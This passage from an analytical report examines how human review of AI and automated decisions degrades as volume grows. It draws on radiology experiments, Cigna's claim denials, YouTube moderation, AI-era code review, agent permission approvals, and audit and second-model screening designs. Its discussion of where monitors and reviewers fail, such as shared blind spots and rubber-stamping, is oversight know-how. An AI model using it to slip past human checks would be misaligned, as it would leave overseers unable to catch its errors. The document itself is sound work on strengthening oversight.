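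Experience helped, but the experts still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies that found a similar weakness in professional pilots. The pilots followed faulty prompts, or failed to act on problems the system had missed, about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to notice the mistake was in front of them.

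Dratsch and colleagues did not vary the radiologists' workload, so their experiment cannot show whether automation bias gets worse as workload rises. It seems likely to, because agreeing with a suggestion is usually quicker than overruling it. For example, a caseworker with a long queue has a reason to agree with the system if disagreeing requires a written justification and agreeing takes one click.

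### Losing practice

The same World Economic Forum article argues that reviewers stay competent by doing the work that the AI system now does for them. In its hypothetical example, a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. There is some evidence from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22%.

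This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the same months, so loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The risk may also differ by type of work. Reviewers at the benefits agency still get plenty of practice on difficult claims, since they decide 200 a day, but they no longer see the ordinary claims that the system settles alone and may gradually forget what those look like.

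The article recommends regular practice without the AI system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. If the agency's reviewers spent a tenth of their review hours on this practice, deciding claims from scratch, review capacity would fall from 60 hours a day to 54, and the team would reach its limit at 2,700 claims a day instead of 3,000. An agency under pressure is likely to cancel the practice first, because cancelling it doesn't delay anyone's claim.

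### From the laboratory to the review desk

None of these experiments tested caseworkers checking an AI system's decisions as volume grew. Searching an image for a knife takes seconds, and the knife is either there or not. A benefits reviewer has to read documents, apply rules and perhaps telephone someone. She may find errors that are not visible in the file, because the evidence is in a payslip that the claimant has not sent.

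Real review could be better than the experiments suggest, because reviewers may know which claims tend to go wrong, can ask a colleague, and know that a mistake could make someone lose her home. It could also be worse, because people in an experiment know that someone is scoring them, and they finish after an hour or two. A reviewer may never learn whether she was right, so she may not get the feedback that helped Wolfe's volunteers.

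The medical studies are closer to AI review because they involve professionals doing their own jobs. They support the view that people make more errors when they rush and when they are given wrong suggestions, but their percentages do not apply to benefits claims or computer code. A deployer that wants a figure for its own reviewers has to measure it on its own cases, at the workload it expects.

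### Cigna's medical directors

The US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check claims for common, low-cost tests. It checks whether the diagnosis on the claim is one for which Cigna considers the test necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. PxDx applies a fixed rule, not a trained model, and Cigna (2025), answering a lawsuit, denied that it is even an "algorithm". But as in many AI deployments, a person signs off on a computer's result.

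In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on company documents and interviews with former officials. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 60,000 hours at the 12 minutes per claim that the invented benefits agency allows. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 40 hours of work at that speed. "We literally click and submit", a former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

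The quick review made it affordable to deny so many claims. Previously, a nurse and then a medical director reviewed a claim before Cigna denied it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often paid small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, which was less than a full review would have cost. As with Robodebt, Cigna could pursue many small sums only by skipping the slow step.

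Cigna disputes most of this. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the process exists to speed up payment of routine claims and cannot deny anyone care because it starts after treatment. Only a small subset of services goes through it, according to a company statement quoted by Hilton in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It also said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

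Patients filed the lawsuit in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for wrongly denied benefits, because they had not identified terms in their insurance plans that entitled them to payment (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he rejected the view that it is enough if "a medical director pushes the button". At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling did not decide how long the doctors spent or what they read.

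On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The two sides proposed in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs respond by 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

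Even if the 1.2-second figure is right, it does not prove that the denials were wrong. A former Cigna executive who helped create the process said it merely found claims that the company had a right to deny. A longer review would have changed nothing when the list was right, but a doctor who spent a second on a claim and did not open the patient's file could hardly have noticed if the list was wrong for that patient.

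The case shows the difference between a nominal reviewer and an effective one. A nominal reviewer has their name on the decision and formal power to change it. An effective reviewer would change a wrong decision much of the time, which requires seeing the relevant evidence and having time to think about it. Cigna's medical directors were nominal reviewers, and part of the dispute is whether they were also effective.

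At least one patient did win on appeal. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so there could be few successful appeals even if many denials were wrong.

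### YouTube with fewer moderators

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human moderators home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without a person checking them first. This is a rare case of a large company suddenly reducing human review and publishing figures from before and after.

| Google's transparency reports, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
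| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

YouTube had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. In a blog post that August, it said it had accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety to catch more harmful videos. Most uploaders had also received no formal penalty when their videos were removed without human review. In September, YouTube told the Financial Times it was bringing back more human moderators. Removals fell to just under 8 million in the third quarter.

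The doubled success rate suggests that human moderators had been preventing many wrongful removals. The comparison is imperfect because people also uploaded and watched different videos during lockdown, and the first quarter included the last two weeks of March. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals in each period, so the appeals show that errors became more common among disputed removals, but not how many of the other 11 million were mistakes. They also provide no information about harmful videos that stayed up.

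Everyone knew that YouTube's moderators were absent, so the company could prepare for more appeals and suspend its penalties. An organisation whose reviewers are present but overloaded has less reason to take such precautions.

### Code review when output doubles

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can comment on before it becomes part of the code. AI tools let programmers write changes faster, but someone still has to read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

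Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, those active in a given month wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because the number of developers also grew, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

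| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled, as would be expected if people cannot easily expand the attention they have for careful reading. The total number of changes tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

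A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, and some reviewers may have left fewer comments because the AI reviewer had already made them. Review also thinned for code that wasn't written by AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging, when a change becomes part of the code. Reviewers apparently gave them at least as much attention as other code, but had less attention to give each pull request overall.

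*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source projects. The share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% for code without signs of AI use, and was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted code. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably caused most of it. For a group the study calls fleet operators, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% among projects active throughout. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of code.

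*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although they were merged faster. These findings need not conflict, because long discussions of a few contested changes can raise the average even when most changes receive no comments. Neither finding can safely be generalised to programming as a whole.

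### Why flat reverts do not settle the matter

The company that He and colleagues studied saw no obvious drop in quality. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If human review had been catching many faults, one might expect reverts to rise once people looked less closely.

Reverts might not reveal all the faults that reviewers miss. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, and a security weakness or a confusing design may go unnoticed for years. Changes merged in April 2026 had hardly any time to cause trouble before the data ended. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the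 extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

A small rise in reverts is also hard to see. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20. If weaker review lets ten more faulty changes through, and developers find and revert two of them that month, reverts rise from 20 to 22. The number would normally vary by four or five from month to month, so an increase of two would look like ordinary variation.

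Quality may have held, either because the AI reviewer caught what people no longer looked for or because human review had never caught much. If so, the company would have saved its engineers a lot of tedious work with little harm. But the figures could look the same if undiscovered faults were accumulating. He and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, and their data support no stronger claim. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on tool spending, and developers chose when to start using it.

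### Approving what agents ask to do

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often ask for approval before they run a command or change a file, so the number of requests grows with the number of agents. The published figures come from the developers. Anthropic says that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

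A 93% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would have the same rate if 93% of the requests were harmless. These figures do not include how often users approve harmful requests, which is the more important measure. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of their attention.

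Watching agents becomes harder when there are several of them. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described running about five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten in a browser. He is an expert, and his habits don't show how ordinary users work. But if each of ten agents asked for permission every five minutes, one person would face a request every 30 seconds on average. That person could answer without reading much or let the agents proceed without asking, and the record would show human approval only in the first case.

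### Green's objection to requiring human oversight

If reviewers often fall short, requiring human review may do harm. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. The policies rely on people to spot bad recommendations and overrule them. Green reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot do this reliably, whatever the policy requires.

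Green then argues that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency that could not defend letting software decide a claim can defend it by adding a person to sign off. That person reassures the public without making the decisions much better. When something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the person who signed, who had little control, rather than on the managers and vendors who chose the system. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which should first justify using the algorithm at all and then show by experiment that its people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives should be able to examine that evidence before the system goes into use.

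The usual reply is that Green's evidence counts against bad review, not review in general. The World Economic Forum article makes this case in recommending reviewers who have the authority to overrule a decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. People with time, information and authority do correct mistakes. Officers who obtained payslips cut Robodebt debts from thousands of dollars to hundreds or to nothing. An independent doctor who opened a medical record reversed Cigna's refusal, and YouTube restored 161,000 videos on appeal in three months.

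But in all these successes, someone had already disputed the decision. The reviewer knew there might be an error and often had new evidence. A person checking the four-hundredth routine case of the month has neither advantage. The examples show that people can correct a machine under good conditions, but not that they will when most cases are fine and the queue is long.

The evidence supports Green's factual premise better than it supports a general conclusion that oversight is useless. Reviewers in the radiology experiments still caught many errors when working at double speed and when given a wrong suggestion, and in the benefits agency's case even hurried review would be better than none. His practical demand fits the evidence well, because the presence of a reviewer is such weak evidence of how many errors that reviewer catches. For systems that grow, the demand needs an addition, because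 evidence that reviewers were effective at launch applies to the workload they had then. The benefits agency has never measured how many wrong suggestions its reviewers catch at 12 minutes a claim, although its approval depends on their catching most of them. It would also need to measure how many they catch at 6 minutes a claim before letting volume rise enough to force reviews that short.

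## Ways to make limited human review go further

If shorter reviews would let too many errors through, a deployer can keep full-length reviews and choose more carefully which cases get them. It can refer a case to a reviewer only when the likely benefit outweighs the delay, check a random sample, use a second AI system to look for errors, or limit how many cases come in. Each method leaves a different part of the work without human review, so each can miss different failures.

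### Weighing a referral against the queue

In 2023 Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe how platforms commonly cope. Software estimates how harmful a post is likely to be, removes it if the estimate is above an upper threshold, keeps it if below a lower one, and sends anything in between to a reviewer. Because the thresholds are fixed, borderline posts pile up on busy days, while on quiet days reviewers have time to check posts that the software has already decided on its own.

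Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that takes the queue into account. The software assigns each new post to a type, such as posts with similar wording, and immediately keeps or removes it. Keeping it risks leaving a harmful post up, and removing it risks taking down a harmless one. The software chooses the option with the lower expected loss, r, for each period that the post would attract viewers. If posts of this type attract viewers for ℓ periods, trusting the software costs r × ℓ on average. A referral could avoid most of that loss, but it makes other posts wait longer. The rule measures this delay by Q, the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and refers the new post if

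β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The factor β determines how much expected loss justifies adding another post to the queue. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(K × ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest time that posts of any type attract viewers. When a reviewer becomes available, they take the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, with extra weight for types that are quick to review.

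Suppose there are two types of post, and both attract viewers for 800 periods, so β is 1/40. A wrong decision causes a loss of one unit per period. Half the posts of the first type are harmful, so the software is wrong half the time whether it keeps or removes them, and r is 0.5. The left side is then 10, so the software refers a new post if ten or fewer of that type are waiting. Of the second type, 95% are harmful. The software removes them all and is wrong 5% of the time, so r is 0.05, the left side is 1, and it refers a new post only if at most one of that type is waiting. The queues never exceed 11 and 2 posts, however many arrive, and the software's decision stands for posts it doesn't refer.

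Lykouris and Weng compare policies in a case where posts arrive twice as fast as the reviewer can check them. If the software refers nothing, every post carries its full expected loss. If it refers everything, the queue grows until most posts have lost their audience before the reviewer sees them. Both policies lose more than the best use of the reviewer would, and this extra loss grows in proportion to ℓ, the longest lifetime of a post. Under the congestion-aware rule, the extra loss grows only with the square root of ℓ. A fixed threshold can do as badly as referring nothing, because in the worst case every post falls just outside it. Lykouris and Weng report substantial improvements in simulations, but they did not try the rule on a live platform.

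The rule treats identical cases differently, since a post that would be reviewed on a quiet day may not be on a busy one. That may be acceptable for posts, but two claimants with the same circumstances could reasonably object. The model also treats reviewers as always right, which the experiments on hurried and misled radiologists contradict. And while a post just stays up or down until it is reviewed, a claimant may have no money during the wait. A benefits agency would have to count that hardship as part of the harm from delay.

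Routing also affects what the software can learn. It learns from reviewers' decisions, so if nobody reviews a type of post, the software may go on misjudging it. Lykouris and Weng show this with an example in which half of texts and 95% of videos are harmful. The software starts with the odds for texts but no information about videos. Because texts attract viewers for 96 times as long as videos do, their queue is always longer, so reviewers always take texts and never review a video. The software therefore gets no evidence against videos and leaves them all up. This happens even if the software starts with a deliberately high estimate of the loss from unfamiliar types.

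Their remedy is a second queue that holds one post at a time, from a type that the software cannot yet confidently call harmful or harmless. Reviewers take this post before anything else. A growing deployment needs something like this, because growth tends to bring unfamiliar cases when reviewers are busiest with familiar ones.

### Abstaining when unsure

A system can also refer a case when it cannot narrow the possibilities to one answer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. If the list contains exactly one answer, the system acts on that answer. Otherwise, it abstains and sends the case to a person.

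Suppose the invented benefits agency wants its system to choose between paying and refusing claims. It collects past claims whose right answers it knows and sets an error allowance, α, of 10%. The model gave "pay" a probability of at least 0.30 in 90% of the claims the agency should have paid, and gave "refuse" at least 0.40 in 90% of those it should have refused. These two numbers become the thresholds for new claims. If the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.80, "refuse" has only 0.20, which is below its threshold, so the system pays. If "pay" has a probability between 0.30 and 0.60, both answers meet their thresholds and a person decides.

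Separate thresholds for the two answers matter when one of them is rare. With a single threshold, the plausible answers can include the right one in 90% of cases overall but miss it in most cases where the rare answer is right. In tests on 15 public datasets, they included the right answer in only 30.5% of rare cases with a single threshold, compared with 92.2% with separate ones.

If new claims resemble the past ones, the right answer will be on the list for at least 90% of each group. Up to one in ten people entitled to money could still get an automatic refusal without violating this guarantee. The agency tolerates one serious error in about 667 claims, so it would need a far smaller α, which leaves both answers on the list more often. Even at 10%, the method abstained on 38% of cases on average across the datasets, and a version that also weighs the consequences of errors abstained on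 72%. If the agency referred 38% of its 2,000 daily claims, it would need about 153 hours of review a day, and it has 60.

Under the scheme, an agency short of reviewers raises α until referrals fit the hours available. With α at 15%, the agency's thresholds might rise to 0.40 for "pay" and 0.50 for "refuse". People would then see only claims whose probability of "pay" is between 0.40 and 0.50. Raising α reduces referrals only up to a point. If both thresholds rose to 0.55, neither answer would be plausible for a claim near 0.50, and the scheme sends such claims to people too. Raising α further would then increase referrals again.

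When the system adjusts α in this way, a staffing shortage can raise the error rate without a manager having to approve the change. At 3,000 claims a day and a 10% referral rate, the agency's ten reviewers can just handle the 300 referrals. If three of them leave, the remaining seven have 42 hours a day, enough to review 210 claims, so the system raises α until it refers only 7%. It then decides 90 more claims a day without review. If it is seriously wrong on one in 100 of these, and reviewers would have caught nine out of ten such errors, about 0.8 more serious errors reach claimants each day, which is over a quarter of the agency's daily limit of three.

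The agency could avoid this by setting a maximum α and letting claims wait once the system reaches it. The shortage would then show up as a queue, which managers and claimants can see.

The adjustment is untested, because the benchmark kept α at 10% in all 3,150 runs. The most favourable cost figure, 0.021 per case, is for the version that abstains on 72% of cases, and it is possible only if reviews are practically free. At a more realistic price for reviews, the method still cost 39% less than the best fixed threshold. That advantage disappears if reviewers are wrong on more than about 18% of the cases they receive, and the calculation assumes that their error rate does not change with the number of cases. The thresholds also become unreliable when the agency has fewer than about 50 past examples of the rare answer, or when new claims differ from old ones.

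### Auditing at random

Routing and abstention both rely on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, so both miss errors the system makes with high confidence. A sample audit can find these errors because it selects cases at random. The reviewer decides each sampled case from scratch, then compares her answer with the system's.

An audit needs many cases to find a rare error. If the failure rate is 0.0005, the highest that the agency's test could not rule out, an audit needs about 5,990 independent cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The rule of three, used in reverse, gives roughly the same number by dividing 3 by the failure rate.

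At 2,000 claims, the agency has 20 spare review hours a day, enough for 100 audits of 12 minutes each. The table shows what happens as claims increase and the number of reviewers stays the same.

| Claims a day | Spare hours | Cases audited a day | Days until a 95% chance of finding an error | Serious errors made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 2,550 | 9 | 45 | 133 | 170 |
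| 2,850 | 3 | 15 | 399 | 569 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | Never | No limit |

The agency would often find an error sooner, after an average of 20 days at 2,000 claims a day and 44 days at 2,550. Growth in claims uses up audit hours first, because claimants are waiting for reviews but not for audits. When claims rise by 28%, the number of audited cases falls by 55%, and the agency may make almost three times as many serious errors before it finds one. At 3,000 claims a day, reviewers have no spare time but still keep up on average, and the agency can learn of confident errors only through complaints and appeals.

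The agency can reserve hours for audits, but those hours are then unavailable for referrals on busy days, so its reviewers run out of time at a lower volume. If it reserves 10 hours a day, it can always audit 50 cases a day, enough for a 95% chance of finding an error within 120 days. The other 50 hours cover referrals from up to 2,500 claims a day, down from 3,000. If it reserved 20 hours, the remaining 40 would be fully booked at the original 2,000 claims.

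The figure of 5,990 cases is optimistic in two ways. If auditors miss 40% of the serious errors they review, as people may when errors are rare, they need almost 10,000 cases, or 100 days at the original volume. Errors may also cluster. If they all come from a fault that occurs on one day in 21, as in the earlier example, auditing 100 cases a day for 60 days has only about an 85% chance of finding an error.

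Finding one error also leaves the rate uncertain, because one serious error in 5,990 cases is compatible with any true rate from about one in 240,000 to one in 1,100. The error gives the agency a reason to look for a cause but little basis for predicting how many errors a larger volume would bring.

An agency that knows where serious errors are likely can find them faster. If 80% of them occur in an identifiable fifth of claims, the error rate there is one in 500, and auditing about 1,500 of those claims gives a 95% chance of finding one. At 100 claims a day, that takes 15 days instead of 60. But an audit confined to that fifth would miss errors elsewhere, including those in new kinds of claim that may arrive as volume grows, so the agency would still need to audit a random sample of the rest.

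### Screening with a second model

A second AI system can check every decision when there are too many for people to review. It receives the same claim and the first system's answer, scores how likely the answer is to be wrong, and sends the cases with the highest scores to a human reviewer. The reviewer then sees a small set of cases in which errors are more common than in the full set.

Suppose the first system makes one serious error a day among the 1,800 claims it settles alone. A second system catches 80% of these errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other claims. Reviewers then get about 37 flagged claims a day, which take 7.4 hours to review and include an average of 0.8 serious errors. If they instead audited 100 random claims a day, they would spend 20 hours a day and find a serious error about once every 20 days. If the second system performs this well, reviewers find over 40 times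 as many errors per hour as they would by random auditing. They are still looking for something rare, because only one flagged claim in 46 contains a serious error.

The 80% may not hold, because the second system can share the first one's blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. If the second system makes the same mistake on half of the first one's errors, it cannot catch more than half of them. Yet the number of flagged claims would hardly change, since nearly all of them are false alarms, so reviewers could not tell from their workload that the screen had become less effective.

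*Flow-by-Flow* objects to AI checks on the grounds that a probabilistic system that verifies another must itself be verified, so approval based on an unverified checker "certifies what has not been reviewed". The checker does need to be verified, but people can do that by measuring how often it is wrong on a sample, without repeating all of its work.

The sample has to include claims that the second system did not flag, because reviewing flagged claims shows how many alarms were false but not which errors the system missed. As with ordinary audits, rare errors take a long time to find. If the second system misses one serious error every five days, auditors must check about 26,000 random unflagged claims to have a 95% chance of finding one, which takes 264 days at 100 a day. Planting known errors is quicker. If the agency plants 100 and the system catches 80, the true catch rate for errors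 of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. But the people who invent the errors may not think of the kinds that both systems miss.

For common errors, a small human sample can correct the second system's count. The agency takes the share of all claims that the system judges wrong, then adds the average difference between the human and the machine judgements on a random sample:

corrected error rate = machine's rate on all claims + average (human judgement − machine judgement) on the sample

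Each judgement counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of claims contain a minor error and the machine disagrees with a careful reviewer on 2% of claims, equally often in each direction. With the correction, 1,000 human reviews give about as precise an estimate as 4,500 would without the machine. But if only one claim in 2,000 contains a serious error, disagreements on 2% of claims would far outnumber the errors, and the agency would get a better estimate from the human reviews alone. A second model is therefore least useful for measuring rare, serious failures, which matter most here, although it may still help to find them.

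### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI screening can reduce human work without reducing detection comes from breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women in Sweden to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on high-scoring images.

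The Lancet published the trial's final results in January 2026. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. An earlier analysis, in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, reported the number of readings and the cancers radiologists found at screening.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
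| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range of 35% lower to 18% higher. This suggests that AI-assisted screening is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it is better. The higher sensitivity also calls for some caution, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

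Several features made this setting favourable. A radiologist still read every examination, so the saving came from removing a second check where the risk seemed low. The benefits agency has no second reader to remove, and the trial is not evidence for going from one human check to none. The software only looked for signs of one disease in one kind of image, and radiologists could check its advice against the same image. The screening programme decided how many women to invite, so AI could not sharply increase the number of cases.

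The MASAI researchers could also identify missed cancers, because these usually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening and could be linked to the original examination. Without such follow-up, MASAI could have reported a lower workload but not whether the method was safe. By contrast, a person wrongly refused a benefit may give up, and then nobody records the error.

The trial used one AI product in one country, and it did not separate the effect of choosing who gets two readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It also compared two ways of working at a given volume, so it did not test whether radiologists would perform as well with more women to screen. If the time per reading stays the same, a 44% reduction in readings would let the same radiologists handle about 80% more women.

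### Capping what comes in

None of the methods so far limits how much AI produces. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that limiting output is the only lasting solution where errors have very serious consequences and no mechanical check can establish the right answer. Naito reasons that people or companies remain legally responsible for errors, a person can check only so much in a day, and commercial pressure keeps increasing what AI produces. Naito concludes that output will eventually exceed what people can check, and review will become a formality.

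Naito adds that growth makes reviewers worse. People who read a great deal of AI text come to regard its style as normal and stop noticing its errors. Because they report fewer errors, nothing prompts the organisation to slow down until a serious failure exposes many old mistakes at once. Naito argues that better models do not solve the problem, because reviewers trust them more and the error rate never reaches zero.

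The paper concludes that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use in high-loss fields must shrink. It predicts that institutions will exclude such systems from the most dangerous fields, including medical judgements that directly affect human life. For other high-loss uses, it proposes limiting how many AI-assisted cases each reviewer may approve per day and banning the approval of several at once. The approve button would stay inactive for a set time after a case opens, and AI would be allowed to handle only a limited share of a process.

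The daily limit and the delay fit the evidence on hurried review, and they would have prevented the 50 denials in ten seconds that a former Cigna doctor described. But a reviewer can spend the delay looking at something else.

*Flow-by-Flow*, a later preprint by Naito, develops the idea for institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Submissions to these institutions can rise suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The paper also cites research on US patent examiners whose promotions gave them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

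The paper compares adding reviewers with slowing growth. If the work grows by a fraction g each year and capacity stays fixed, the work exceeds capacity after

t = log(s) ÷ log(1 + g)

years, where s is capacity divided by the present amount of work. The benefits agency has 60 review hours for 40 hours of work, so s is 1.5. With 30% annual growth it runs out of capacity after about a year and a half. Doubling the number of reviewers postpones that by 2.6 years, and so would doubling it again, at twice the cost. Cutting growth to 15% a year would nearly double the original time. By the same formula, a saving as large as MASAI's would last a little over two years at 30% growth.

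The proposed design first limits how many submissions each verified person can make in a given period. It then estimates how much work each submission will create, using features that software can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. It divides each count that is above the field's median by that median and multiplies the results, so a submission with twice the median on three counts scores 8. The cap on review time mentioned earlier then applies to submissions that join the queue.

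Submissions above the limits require an extra step that takes up the submitter's time. In one version, someone waits at an office for two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the threshold. According to the paper, a fee would not work as well, because one large enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. The paper presents waiting only to show that such a step is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away.

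Submitters will also adapt to fees and limits. When the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. AI can help submitters rewrite a submission to stay just below each limit. Limits can also face legal challenges. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting the number of claims per application, and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

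To estimate the benefit, the paper simulates 100,000 combinations of assumed growth rates and other parameters. Compared with adding reviewers alone, the full design postpones overload in 91% of them, by a median of three years. If the score halves the work at first but loses its effect within five years, the design does better in only 20% of combinations and worse in 31%. The paper acknowledges that the ranges are guesses, so these percentages describe how the model behaves and are not evidence that the design works. Even when it works, half of the demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median case, and the institution has to turn submissions away or make them wait.

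Both papers are preprints, the first explicitly labelled as not peer-reviewed, and neither tests its proposals in a real institution. The first paper's author discloses running a company that sells advice on AI governance. These limitations don't make the argument wrong, but a large randomised trial should carry more weight where the two conflict.

*The Supervision Paradox* and the MASAI trial conflict over whether AI use must shrink where errors cause large losses. Missing a cancer is a large loss, yet MASAI's radiologists did less reading with AI and detected at least as many cancers. *The Supervision Paradox* responds to the objection that AI may err less than people by arguing that error rates from controlled tests may not hold in practice, and that using AI changes how well people perform. MASAI addresses both points because it measured how radiologists and software performed together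 in routine screening. However, it does not fully refute the paper's claim, because the paper predicts a decline in autonomous use and a radiologist read every examination in MASAI. Enrollment also lasted less than two years, so the trial cannot rule out a slow decline in radiologists' skill.

Naito's second paper drops much of the disputed argument. It covers only fields with an open population of submitters and excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because there the institution controls the caseload and improvements in review may keep pace. The danger then depends less on how serious an error is than on whether volume can grow beyond what reviewers can check. This claim is more plausible, and MASAI does not contradict it.

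The benefits agency falls between the two cases. It cannot control how many people lose their jobs. Each of them normally files one claim, so a limit per person would achieve little, and turning claimants away would defeat the agency's purpose. It could instead cap the number of claims the AI system handles, for instance at 2,550 a day, and give the rest to clerks. This would protect the time for each review, but only if the clerks and the reviewers are different people.

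## Setting volume thresholds and carrying out the reassessment

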